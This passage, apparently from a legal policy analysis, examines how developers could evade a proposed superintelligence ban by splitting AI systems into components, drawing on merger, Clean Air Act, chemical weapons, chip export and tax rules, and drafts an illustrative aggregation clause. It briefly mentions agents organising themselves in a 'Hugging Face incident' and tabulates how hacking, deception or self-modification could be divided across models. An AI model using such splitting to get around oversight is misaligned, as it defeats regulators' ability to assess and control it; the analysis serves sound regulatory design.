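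Suppose a company buys $80 million of shares in a rival in March and another $60 million in September. Neither purchase alone exceeds the threshold, but the second would bring the buyer's holding to $140 million, so the buyer may have to report it. (For totals up to $535.5 million, a report is required only if the companies are also above a certain size.) The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregate total amount of voting securities and assets*, defines the total as "the sum of" the shares and assets the buyer would hold. Shaffer (2024), an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), confirmed in an email to someone planning a filing that this method applies unless a separate rule on deliberate avoidance does.

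Purchases of assets, such as factories, follow a different rule. According to the FTC's overview of aggregation, when a buyer that already has assets from a seller wants more from the same seller, the earlier purchase broadly counts only if it took place within the previous 180 days. A buyer can therefore keep the two purchases from being added together by waiting. Waiting doesn't help with shares, because the ones the buyer still holds are counted whenever they were bought. A drafter who wanted to add up a developer's models would do better to count every model the developer has than only those it trained in the past year.

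A law that adds parts together also needs a rule for deciding which parts are related. When the FTC totals a buyer's shares in a company, it includes the buyer's shares in any other company that company controls, so splitting the target into subsidiaries does not reduce the total. California's SB 53 similarly counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

One exception in the merger rules would be dangerous to copy for AI. If a buyer reported its purchase of shares and later buys assets from the same company, the shares no longer count towards the total. That is reasonable for mergers, since the agencies have already had a chance to review the share purchase. But an AI component that passed a test alongside a weak planner could exceed the threshold alongside a strong one, so an assessor would have to count it again in each new combination.

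### Gas wells across 43 square miles

Large sources of air pollution in the United States need permits under the Clean Air Act, which gives companies a reason to present one large source as several small ones. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore combines polluting activities into one source if, and only if, they belong to the same industrial category, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control.

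The EPA wrote this test in 1980, after a federal appeals court told it to group activities by factors such as proximity and ownership. The agency wanted a result close to the "common sense notion of a plant". In the EPA memorandum *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*, Idsal (2019) recounts that the agency considered adding a condition about how the activities worked together. It rejected the condition because officials would have had to carry out "numerous, fine-grained analyses", whereas looking up an industrial category was much easier.

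Officials nevertheless began to consider function when deciding whether two properties were "adjacent". Judge Suhrheinrich (2012), in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA*, listed some of their decisions.

| Sites | Distance apart | EPA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Two bulk gas terminals | 0.9 miles | Separate sources, because they had no functional relationship |
| Two facilities with a pipeline between them | 1.8 miles | One source |
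| A brewery and the landfarm it depended on | 6 miles | One source |
| A pump station and a production site across a lake | 21.5 miles | One source |
| A mine and a plant with a pipeline between them | 35 to 40 miles | Distance alone did not prevent them from being one source |

The nearest pair counted as two sources and much more distant pairs as one, so function had largely replaced distance.

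Summit Petroleum challenged this approach. It owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, and about a hundred wells that supplied the plant through Summit's own pipelines. The wells were spread over 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons of the relevant pollutants a year. The threshold for a major source was 100 tons of any one pollutant, and adding the sulphur dioxide from a single well would take the plant over it. The EPA decided that the plant and wells were adjacent because they were "truly interrelated".

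Two of the three judges disagreed. Suhrheinrich wrote for the majority that "adjacent" refers to physical closeness, and that the purpose of two facilities does not affect how near they are. He added that the EPA had considered a functional test in 1980 and rejected it. The majority was struck by how well the case illustrated the agency's original worry, since Summit and the EPA had spent nearly five years on the question, with at least 25 conference calls and "a small mountain of paper".

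Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented, arguing that the EPA had considered distance and had used function to help decide whether a given distance was close enough. The pipelines also physically connected the sites and served only this operation. Her argument is sensible for gas wells, but the majority's ruling shows that a court may refuse to let a regulator read function into a word like "adjacent" when the text doesn't mention it. A legislature that wants an AI law to depend on how components work together should say so explicitly in the law.

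The EPA followed the ruling only in the four states that the court covers, until another appeals court struck down that policy in 2014 for treating regions differently. The agency then changed the rule itself for oil and gas in *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016). Under the new test, quoted in Winston & Strawn's *EPA Finalizes Source Determination Rule for Oil and Gas Sector* (2016), equipment is adjacent if it is on the same surface site, or on sites within a quarter of a mile of each other that "share equipment". Idsal explains that the rule required shared equipment because unrelated oil and gas sites can be very close together.

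For every other industry, the 2019 memorandum returned to a test of physical proximity alone, but set no specific distance. States that run their own approved permit programmes may take a different view.

This history now affects AI companies because many of them want gas turbines next to their data centres. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* notes that a data centre and its power plant may exceed a threshold only if they count as one source. EPA's web page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, which the agency updated in October 2026, includes the 2019 memorandum. Companies can also use clear rules on aggregation to avoid it. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* tells clients that the material explains how to "ensure that emissions from nearby sites under common control are not counted together".

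In April 2026 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over 27 gas turbines in Mississippi. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI and a subsidiary ran the turbines without a permit, and that the turbines could together emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides. That total is nearly seven times the permit threshold of 250 tons a year, though the average turbine could emit only about 63 tons. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the case is going ahead.

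Of the EPA's three conditions, common control is the easiest to apply to AI. Distance matters little, since two models on different continents can work together almost as well as two in the same building. The "share equipment" condition is more promising, and an AI law could similarly count products together if they have the same owner and are connected, for example by a shared database or an interface that lets one call another. An inspector could check both facts without first working out what the whole system can do.

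### Weapons stored in pieces

A binary chemical weapon contains two chemicals in separate compartments. After someone fires the weapon, the chemicals mix and produce a poison such as a nerve agent. If a treaty banned only the finished poison, a government that kept the two chemicals in different warehouses would not count as owning a chemical weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents states from avoiding its ban by keeping a weapon's parts separate. It defines "chemical weapons" as three kinds of item, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them), munitions specifically designed to release the poison, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the ban, explains that each component is therefore a chemical weapon, whether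 or not anyone has assembled it.

The treaty goes further than adding the parts together. The EPA has to find enough wells for their combined emissions to exceed 100 tons, but under the treaty an empty shell of the right design is already a chemical weapon. If a superintelligence ban used the same words, a planner specifically designed to direct superhuman experts could count as a superintelligence by itself, before anyone had built any of the experts.

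Such a broad clause needs strong limits, because many precursors have ordinary industrial uses. The treaty exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, as long as their "types and quantities" fit those purposes. A factory owner with a plausible use for one tonne of a precursor would have trouble explaining a thousand. Quantity is less informative for AI, because a company needs only one copy of a model's weights, whether its purposes are good or bad, and can make more at almost no cost. An inspector might learn more from how much computing power the company uses to run the copies.

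The treaty also defines a "key component" of binary weapons, the precursor that does most to determine how toxic the product is and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals. Under the rules in *Order of destruction*, a government that has to destroy some of the key component must also destroy a matching amount of the other component. Inspectors calculate that amount from the weapon's recipe.

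An assessor could look for a key component in an AI system by replacing one part at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with the Researcher in TasteVal, and the scores varied greatly. To compare the two roles properly, the assessor would also have to vary the Coder. But AI components, unlike the chemicals in a binary weapon, have no known recipe from which inspectors can tell in advance which ones belong together. A model built to answer customers' questions could later become part of almost anything.

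### Chips made to fit under a limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with.

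Nvidia's A100 chip met both criteria. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which processed data just as fast but exchanged it at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar modification of the newer H100. As with the words "all of" in S. 2938, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by giving up one of the required characteristics.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange threshold, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. If the rule had tested only processing power, customers could still have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each scoring below 4,800. The Bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. Other, lower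 thresholds covered some weaker chips.

Suppose a chip scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimetres, giving a density of 6. If the manufacturer splits the design into three equal chips, each scores 1,600 and measures about 267 square millimetres. The density is still 6, so each small chip needs a licence. If the manufacturer splits it into four, each chip scores 1,200 and falls outside the rule. Customers would have to buy and connect four times as many chips, which adds cost and slows the work.

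An official can apply performance density without counting a customer's chips or finding out how the customer connects them, so it isn't an aggregation clause. This helps considerably when the official sees only one shipment. The measure works because density stays the same when a manufacturer makes the chip smaller. Models have no obvious equivalent, because no measurable property of a chemistry model shows how much it would add to a system with a good planner.

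Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the lower thresholds of 2,400. Its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, then said in July that it would grant licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip that scored more than three times the original processing limit, if the government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau's rule of January 2026 allowed such sales case by case, and limited the amount of a product going to China to half the amount going to US customers. The later changes came mostly from a change in policy rather than a newly discovered loophole, but the A800 and H20 show how closely a manufacturer can design a product around a published limit.

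### Why capability does not add up

Dollars, tons and processing operations can be added together. Purchases of $80 million and $60 million always total $140 million, whatever the buyer does with the shares. Capabilities don't add up this way. Two models that both translate well can do no more kinds of work together than one of them can alone, while a planner and a chemistry model may be able to run a research project that neither could attempt alone. Parts can also interfere with each other, as the teams of agents did in Minecraft.

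An assessor can't test each component separately and add up the scores. Someone has to connect the components and test the result, which is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, so 20 components have 1,048,575. At $400,000 a test, testing them all would cost about $419 billion, and that would cover only one way of connecting each combination.

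Instead of testing every combination of the 20 components, an assessor could connect them all to the best available orchestrator and let it ignore any that don't help. If this system falls well short of the threshold, most smaller combinations probably do too. The result would not be certain, because too many tools can make an orchestrator perform worse, so the assessor might also test a few promising smaller sets. This makes testing manageable for a known list of 20 components, but not for the thousands of models that other companies sell or publish, so an aggregation clause still needs a rule that limits which combinations count.

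The narrowest option is to count only combinations that somebody actually runs. Inspectors could then look for definite evidence, such as logs or bills for computing power. The weakness is that the clause wouldn't apply until the superintelligence was already running.

A rule about marketed combinations would apply earlier, and advertisements and manuals would provide the evidence. But a seller could avoid it by leaving customers to work out which products fit together. The chip rule's density test similarly covers chips that a company designs or markets for data centres.

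The broadest of the three would include any reasonably foreseeable combination. It covers a seller who says nothing about combining the parts, and it can apply before anyone connects them. It is also the least predictable. A developer facing a prison sentence could fairly complain that it had to guess what strangers would build. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent uses a similar standard, but that forbidden result is much easier to recognise.

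### An illustrative clause

A clause could use all three rules and attach a lighter duty to the vaguest one. The following draft is the author's illustration and does not come from any bill.

> 1. Two or more AI components are one AI system if they contribute to a common task by using or directing one another's output, and a person
>    - (a) runs them together;
>    - (b) offers them for use together; or
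>    - (c) supplies at least one of them when a reasonable supplier would expect a customer to run that combination after no more than two weeks' work by one programmer.
> 2. An AI component is a running copy of a trained model, or a program that assigns work to trained models or combines their output. Computing power, storage and networks are not AI components.
> 3. An assessor must test the system as a whole, in the strongest arrangement the assessor can reasonably find.
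> 4. Companies under common control count as one person.
> 5. A supplier covered only by 1(c) commits no offence by supplying a component, but must stop supplying it for that combination once it learns that the system is a superintelligence.

The first paragraph combines a functional test, that the components do something together, with a relational test, that some person has a definite connection to the combination. A bank's fraud detector and its canteen planner are not counted together, because they have the same owner but no common task. The two-week limit is arbitrary, like the EPA's quarter-mile limit, but it gives developers and courts a specific number to apply.

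Each running copy of a model counts as a component, so a developer can't avoid the clause by using 10,000 copies of one model instead of 10,000 different models. Agents that never communicate with each other can also form one system if a program combines their answers, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. The third paragraph follows from the fact that a system's capability isn't the sum of its components' capabilities.

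Summit's experience, with five years of letters about a gas plant, suggests that this clause would be slow and expensive to apply. Developers could release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. A legislature would have to set deadlines for assessors and decide whether a developer may keep running the system while waiting for a decision. It might also require developers to hand over a list of the components they run together, so that assessors have this information from the start instead of requesting it letter by letter.

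In the Ardley example, the customer's assembled version is one system under 1(a), and Ardley comes under 1(b) if its affiliates advertise the three products for use together. If they don't, Ardley's position depends on 1(c). A programmer could write the few hundred lines of code in less than two weeks, so the dispute would be over whether Ardley should have expected anyone to connect these particular products.

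### Cloud platforms and the internet

Any clause that depends on function risks combining too much. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, made this objection in the Summit case. Pipelines connect nearly every oil and gas facility to others, so a functional test could in principle join sites across the country. The majority agreed that such a test had "little foreseeable limit". Computers are even better connected than gas wells, so a cloud company might fear that a regulator would treat everything in its data centres as one system.

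The draft clause would not count different customers' models together simply because the same cloud company provides the machines. Computing power isn't an AI component, and two customers' models don't contribute to a common task just because they run in the same building. If one customer connects six models on a rented server, that customer is running them together, and the cloud company is only renting out the server.

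A cloud company that sells models is in a more difficult position. Suppose its catalogue contains 100 models from different developers and software for connecting them. The company arguably offers all of them for use together, so 1(b) could cover the entire catalogue. A drafter could limit 1(b) to particular combinations the seller recommends. But Ardley could then put its three products in one catalogue, recommend nothing, and rely on customers to work out how to combine them.

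It is probably better to keep the wider wording and make it easier to comply with. When components count as one system, an assessor tests them together, and the ban applies only if the result exceeds the threshold. The assessor could test the catalogue once with a strong orchestrator and, if the result was far below the threshold, wait to test it again until the company adds a much better model. A catalogue that came close to the threshold would need frequent testing, because a customer could build something close to a superintelligence from it.

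The internet as a whole falls outside 1(a) and 1(b), because nobody runs all of it or offers it as a product. The clause could still count an agent and some of the services it uses as one system. A search engine, for example, might be included because it uses trained models to rank pages. That does little harm if the people in the comparison can use the same search engine, since the test then measures what the agent adds.

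The petroleum institute also warned that a functional decision would soon be out of date, because producers keep adding and removing wells. The draft clause has the same problem, because a customer can add a model to a scaffold in an afternoon and an assessor may not hear about it for months. Agents that choose their own partners could change the combination every few minutes.

Narrowing the clause to leave out the internet would also exclude a superintelligence that emerged from a market where hundreds of companies' agents hire one another. No person runs such a market as a whole, offers it for sale or could reasonably expect any particular combination of agents, so the clause would not count the superintelligence as a system.

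## What does a ban on deliberate evasion add?

Under the draft aggregation clause, a supplier may be responsible for a combination that one programmer could build in two weeks. A supplier could respond by making its components so awkward to connect that the job takes three weeks. Drafters could raise the limit to a month, but suppliers could then make the job take longer than that. If a supplier made its components awkward to connect in order to avoid the ban, an anti-evasion clause would either make that illegal or require officials to treat the components as easy to connect.

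An anti-evasion clause can cover methods of evasion that its drafter didn't predict. It depends on why someone chose an arrangement, or on whether the arrangement would make sense if the rule didn't exist, so a regulator or prosecutor may have to prove a motive. An aggregation clause doesn't require that proof, because it depends on facts such as who runs which components together.

Without either kind of clause, splitting something up to avoid a rule is often legal. In 1862 the United States put a two-cent duty on bank cheques for $20 or more. The Supreme Court remarked in *United States v. Isham* (1873) that a person who owed $20 had a legal right to pay with two $10 cheques.

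### Apple's five app stores

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose online services connect businesses with their customers. A service is presumed important enough to count if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" services to get around the thresholds. If a company does so, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper.

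Apple told the European Commission that it ran five separate app stores, one for each type of device, and that only the iPhone store exceeded the thresholds. The Commission decided in *DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) that the five were one service, because developers and customers used them all for the same purpose. It also quoted Apple's advertising, "Same Safari. Different device", in treating three versions of the Safari browser as one.

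Apple challenged the decision on its app stores before the General Court of the European Union and lost. *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) cites Article 13, the anti-evasion clause, as a reason to let the Commission consider every fact that might show several services to be one. But the judges did not find that Apple had divided its stores to evade the law. The stores' common use was enough to treat them as one service, so in practice the clause supported an argument about aggregation.

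The European Commission accepted that the iPhone and iPad have separate operating systems. Apple designs each for its own device, and listed 30 functions that only one of them has. Apple had also separated them in 2019, before the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act. The Commission still designated the iPad system in April 2024 after a further investigation, using a power to designate important services that fall below the thresholds. A regulator with such a power doesn't need to prove evasion.

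### Cash, mergers and tax

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Since 1986, federal law has forbidden customers to "structure" transactions, which means splitting them up to evade those reports.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and brought a bag of cash. When the casino told him it would have to report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two, but cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to report it.

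Ratzlaf admitted he had meant to avoid the reports. But the statute punished only people who broke the rule "willfully", and five of the nine justices took this to mean he also had to know structuring was illegal. They pointed out that people may split up cash for fairly harmless reasons, such as a fear that burglars will learn of a bank's reports. Congress changed the law eight months later. Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant meant to evade the reports, but no longer that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

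A shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 every evening because she doesn't want cash in the shop overnight is therefore innocent. If she splits a larger deposit to prevent a report, she is guilty, even if she wants to avoid the report only because she is worried about burglars. An AI ban with the same wording would cover a company that divided a system to avoid the ban, even if its goal was to cure a disease, but not a company that divided the same system only because this was cheaper.

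US merger law has a similar rule. If companies use a device to avoid notifying the authorities, officials disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In 2016 Toshiba wanted to sell a medical-equipment business to Canon and be paid before its financial year ended, which left too little time to notify the authorities and wait for their review. According to the US government's complaint, a newly created company bought the voting shares for about $900, while Canon paid about $6.1 billion, mostly for the right to take over those shares later. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million in 2019 to settle the case. Toshiba had a business reason to hurry, but that did not explain the need for the extra company.

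Tax law developed a test that relies less on motive. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares, which she wanted to sell without paying the tax due on a dividend. In 1928 she created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it six days after creating it, which left her holding the shares. On paper this was a corporate reorganisation, which received favourable tax treatment.

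In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. Gregory still lost because the reorganisation was a sham and the company created for it had never done any business. Congress wrote a version of this reasoning into the tax code in 2010. Where the rule applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

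For AI, an assessor could similarly ask whether dividing a system changes anything except its legal status. Very little else changes when a company moves three models into three affiliates but the same engineers run them on the same computers. Training twelve narrow models instead of one broad one is a substantial technical change, even if the developer does it on legal advice.

### "Violate or circumvent"

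In their summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders and Casar promise penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. People could get up to 20 years in prison, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that this applies "in some cases". Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, defines as dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and ending its business for good.

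The summary doesn't define "circumvent". The word could mean only hidden violations, such as building a forbidden system and faking its test results. It could also include arrangements that fall outside the definition of superintelligence but produce what the ban was meant to prevent. Only the wider meaning would help against decomposition.

*Ratzlaf* supports both sides. The majority was reluctant to treat any word in a criminal statute as redundant, and "circumvent" would add little to "violate" if it covered only violations. But the justices also wrote that they would resolve a real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. A criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids, and an undefined ban on circumvention would leave developers unsure which redesigns are legal.

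Even under the wider meaning, not every way of avoiding the ban can count as circumvention. A company that permanently removes a model's ability to rewrite itself has done what a ban should encourage. If the company instead moves that ability into a second product and tells customers how to connect the two, the danger remains. A prosecutor would have to show that the divided system was a substitute for a forbidden one.

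The summary also doesn't specify a mental state. American courts usually read one into a serious crime when the statute doesn't mention one. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), for example, the government had to prove that the owner of an unregistered machine gun knew his rifle could fire automatically. For an attempt, prosecutors normally have to prove that the defendant intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Here they would probably have to prove that the company meant the parts to reach the forbidden level together, that it began the work, and that it chose the divided design to stay outside the ban.

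A large advantage of punishing attempts is that the parts don't have to work. If a company's plans show that it was trying to build a superintelligence divided into components, a prosecutor may not need to test any combination of them. But a rule against attempts doesn't cover a company that produces such a system by accident.

A company's purpose can be hard to identify because its employees may have different ones. An engineer may divide a system to save money, while an executive approves the plan because it avoids the ban. An American company can be criminally liable for what one employee does as part of the job, if it is partly for the company's benefit, so the executive's motive might be enough. The best evidence of that motive may be in letters to and from lawyers. These are usually confidential unless the client was using the advice to commit a crime or fraud, and the court would still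 be deciding whether the plan was a crime.

Dissolution may also deter a large corporate group less than it seems to. If the group puts the risky work into a small affiliate, a court that dissolves only the affiliate leaves the rest of the business intact. To prevent this, the penalty would need its own rule covering companies under common control.

### Proving why a developer split a system

The main difficulty is that developers routinely divide systems for reasons unrelated to any ban. Small models can be cheaper, separate agents can check one another's work, and narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake. A company that wanted to evade a ban could give the same reasons, and they might be true.

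Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they would have to infer a company's purpose from what it did. The majority in *Ratzlaf* expected juries to infer a defendant's knowledge from conduct in the same way.

| Evidence | Suggests evasion | Suggests ordinary engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company divided the system after the ban passed or after the whole system failed a test | It divided the system earlier, as Apple did with its operating systems |
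| Cost and performance | The divided version costs more and works no better | The divided version is cheaper or more reliable |
| Distance from the threshold | Every part scores just below it, like Ratzlaf's $9,500 cheques | Scores vary widely |
| Reconnection | The company shows customers how to join the parts | The company restricts which parts can exchange data |
| Marketing | The company advertises the parts as one product | It sells the parts to different customers for different jobs |

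This evidence is not conclusive. The split in TasteVal nearly doubled the cost for no measurable gain, which would look suspicious in a commercial product, but its purpose was measurement. Evidence about cost would also become weaker if divided systems improved, because more companies would choose them regardless of the law.

### Making evasion easier to prove

**A main-purpose test** covers companies with mixed motives. The anti-abuse rule in the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 applies to an arrangement if "one of the main purposes" was to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law, and if the arrangement lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. Drafters of an AI ban would have to decide whether to copy the second condition. Including it would let a company with a sound engineering reason escape the ban, but omitting it might put a company at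 risk merely because staff at a design meeting welcomed the chance to avoid the ban.

Britain's general rule against abusive tax schemes also makes proof easier. Officials can prove a main purpose by showing that it can reasonably be inferred from all the circumstances, so they don't have to find out what anyone privately thought. This seems a better model for AI, where a company could easily train its staff not to write down incriminating reasons.

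A presumption of evasion would require the developer to explain why its arrangement is not evasion. The law could presume evasion if, for example, companies under common control supply components that exceed the threshold when connected. The Digital Markets Act uses presumptions to decide which companies are gatekeepers, and companies can rebut them. Apple's iMessage met the numerical thresholds, but Apple gave the European Commission enough reason to doubt that it was an important gateway. After investigating for about five months, the Commission decided not to designate iMessage.

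The Commission also limits which reasons count. In its Apple decision, it said it discards arguments about economic efficiency because they are irrelevant to whether a company is a gatekeeper. An AI law could likewise disregard the fact that a divided system is cheaper, but the clause would then be an aggregation clause for companies under common control rather than a test of purpose.

A presumption of purpose would work for an order to stop running a system, but probably not for a prison sentence. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so a court would be unlikely to let it presume the defendant's purpose.

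**Advance clearance** lets an honest developer ask the regulator about a design before building it. Under the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission whether the measures it plans to take to meet certain duties would be effective. The Commission can decline to answer. If it opens proceedings to specify what the company must do, it must finish within six months, but it can reopen them if the facts change or the company left something out. An AI regulator would need the same power to reopen a case, because a developer could get approval for a harmless set of components and then replace one of them.

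Six months is a long time in AI development. But Cappelletti reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system, so the new agency could examine the system's design during that review. Clearance would mainly protect developers that don't intend to evade the ban, since those that do are unlikely to ask for it. A company that could easily have asked and chose not to would also look worse in court.

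**Duties to disclose architecture** do not depend on motive. A developer would have to tell the regulator which components it runs or sells, how they connect, and when it makes a major change. The Commission can demand any information it considers necessary if it suspects that a company has split its services to avoid the thresholds. It can also designate a company below the thresholds, on the facts available, if the company seriously and persistently obstructs an investigation. Under American tax law, the penalty for a transaction without economic substance rises from 20% to 40% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

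Disclosure is probably the most useful of these measures, because the records would help a regulator apply an aggregation clause even when nobody has tried to evade anything. They would also show a company's reasons from before it had to defend itself in a case. But the regulator would have to protect trade secrets, and a detailed plan of a powerful system would attract thieves.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 blog post, proposes the simpler solution of making developers liable regardless of intent. Its author expects companies to treat fines as a business cost and to approach an AI ban as multinationals approach tax, staying within the letter of the law while defeating most of its purpose. The post therefore calls for precise thresholds and much stronger penalties.

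Liability without intent would remove the need to prove a motive. It would not settle whether three products are one system, and developers could still design products to stay just under a precise threshold, as the A800 chip showed. A twenty-year prison sentence without proof of fault would also be hard to defend. A legislature could instead let the regulator stop a system without proving purpose and require that proof only for prison. American law on structuring made a similar division when Ratzlaf's case reached the Supreme Court. Prosecutors had to prove wilfulness to imprison someone, but the government could seize the money involved without proving it.

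### Would the clause discourage safer designs?

If building from bounded components, as safety advice recommends, could later look like a crime, a cautious company might build one large model instead.

A ban on deliberate evasion shouldn't affect most products built from several components. A company that divides an office assistant into four agents could legally have built it as one model, so it has no ban to evade. Drafters can make this explicit by applying the clause only when the combined system would exceed the threshold, or when the developer meant it to. The clause is most likely to deter developers of systems close to the threshold, where experts may disagree about which side a system is on. Such a developer might build a single model, which it can test once, rather than a set of components whose combinations a prosecutor could test for years.

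A safe harbour would remove much of this pressure. If a developer disclosed how its components connect and let an assessor test them together, the law could provide that dividing the system is not in itself evidence of evasion. The developer would then gain no legal advantage from dividing the system, but could still do so for any safety benefit.

The safe harbour shouldn't permit a system that exceeds the threshold. Suppose two companies build identical divided superintelligences. One sincerely believes that this is the only safe way to build them, while the other's emails discuss fooling the regulator. A clause that depends only on purpose would let the first company continue and stop the second, although their systems are equally dangerous. Purpose is a good basis for deciding whom to punish, but a poor one for deciding which systems may run. Such a clause also wouldn't cover agents that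 organise themselves, as those in the Hugging Face incident did, because no person chose the arrangement.

In the Ardley example, an anti-evasion clause would apply if Ardley had limited its planner's knowledge, or set up the affiliates, to avoid the ban. The separate affiliates would be harder to explain on other grounds than the narrow expert models, which might have been cheaper to train. The customer joined the products to get work done, not to evade the ban, so only the definition itself or an aggregation clause could cover what it built.

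## Would it be better to define superintelligence by its effects?

An effects-based definition could cover what Ardley's customer built without anyone first having to establish which parts belong to it. Some towns limit noise this way. An inspector measures the sound at a neighbour's window, so a factory gains nothing by replacing one loud machine with forty quieter ones that together make the same noise.

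In a law on AI, "effects" could mean harm that has already occurred, such as an attack that shut down a power grid. It could also mean the capacity to cause a harm named in the law, even if nobody uses that capacity. Or it could mean a measurable change in the world that may not be harmful, such as AI research moving twice as fast as before.

A law that applies only after harm occurs would be of little use against superintelligence. Definitions based on capacity or measurable change are more promising, and both kinds can apply regardless of how a developer has divided a system. If a company's computers could together shut down the grid, they have that capacity whether they run one model or a thousand, and a doubling in the speed of research is the same change however many agents did the work.

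Defining superintelligence by its effects avoids these loopholes only if the definition doesn't refer to a system. If it says that "a system" must be able to cause the effect, an assessor still has to decide what counts as part of that system.

### Planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has an effects-based test as well as a test of cognitive performance. In their summary, Sanders and Casar say the effects-based test covers "AI systems that have sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which would include overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government. A system would not have to match or beat people across many domains, so one that was very good at hacking and persuasion but poor at everything else might qualify.

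The plural "AI systems" helps a little. "People who can lift a piano" may mean unusually strong individuals or any four friends, and the summary's phrase is ambiguous in the same way. If it means systems acting together, a thousand agents could qualify even if none would be dangerous alone. The sponsors may have had such groups in mind, since Axios reported that their announcement mentioned the Hugging Face attack. But drafters also use the plural to mean "any system that". The federal Dictionary Act tells courts to read plural words as covering one thing and singular words as covering several, unless the context indicates otherwise, so a court would be unlikely to decide the matter on the plural alone.

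The later version may also have dropped the plural. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Cappelletti both describe it as covering "a system" that can bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. If the bill does use the singular, a developer could cite *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021) to argue that "a system" must have all the necessary capabilities itself. In that case, immigration law required the government to serve "a notice to appear" containing certain information, and officials had split the information between two documents. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that "a" notice meant a single document, despite the Dictionary Act.

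The word "and" in "plan and execute" probably matters more. A developer could sell one product that writes excellent strategies but cannot act on them, and another that carries out instructions but cannot plan. If a court assessed them separately, neither would meet the test. TasteVal divided AI research in a similar way without a measurable loss of performance.

The disempowerment limb may also be weaker at covering systems that would need modification to reach its threshold. In the summary, the cognitive limb includes a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold, but the disempowerment limb has no such wording. If the bill differs in the same way, a developer could argue that a model that needs a new scaffold does not yet "have" the capabilities.

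Whether capabilities are "sufficient" also depends on the rest of the world. A group of agents might be able to take over a country's communications in March but not in June, after engineers fix the weaknesses it would have used. The developer's legal position would change even though its product had not. Conversely, buying more computers to run more copies could make the group's capabilities sufficient.

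### Six precursor characteristics

The bill's separate ban on precursors covers even systems that are far from having the power to overthrow humanity. Reason reports that the text defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. Deployment includes internal use, so a laboratory could not keep such a system for its own staff, whereas it could under S. 2938.

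Under the precursor list, one characteristic is enough to make a system illegal. A developer can escape the "all of" definition in S. 2938 by splitting three characteristics across three products, but each of those products would be illegal under the precursor list.

The developer would have to divide a single characteristic instead. Reason and Roll Call together describe five of the six characteristics, each of which could be divided to some extent.

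| Precursor characteristic | How components could share it |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | One model chooses the experiments and another writes the code |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | One finds a flaw, another writes the program that exploits it, and a third runs the program |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Several models each answer a question that looks harmless alone |
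| Deceiving humans | One component gives false information to another, which passes it on honestly |
| Modifying its own functions | Two components rewrite each other |

Whether these arrangements qualify would again depend on what counts as "a system". If two components that rewrite each other are one system, that system clearly modifies itself, but if they are two systems, each has modified only the other.

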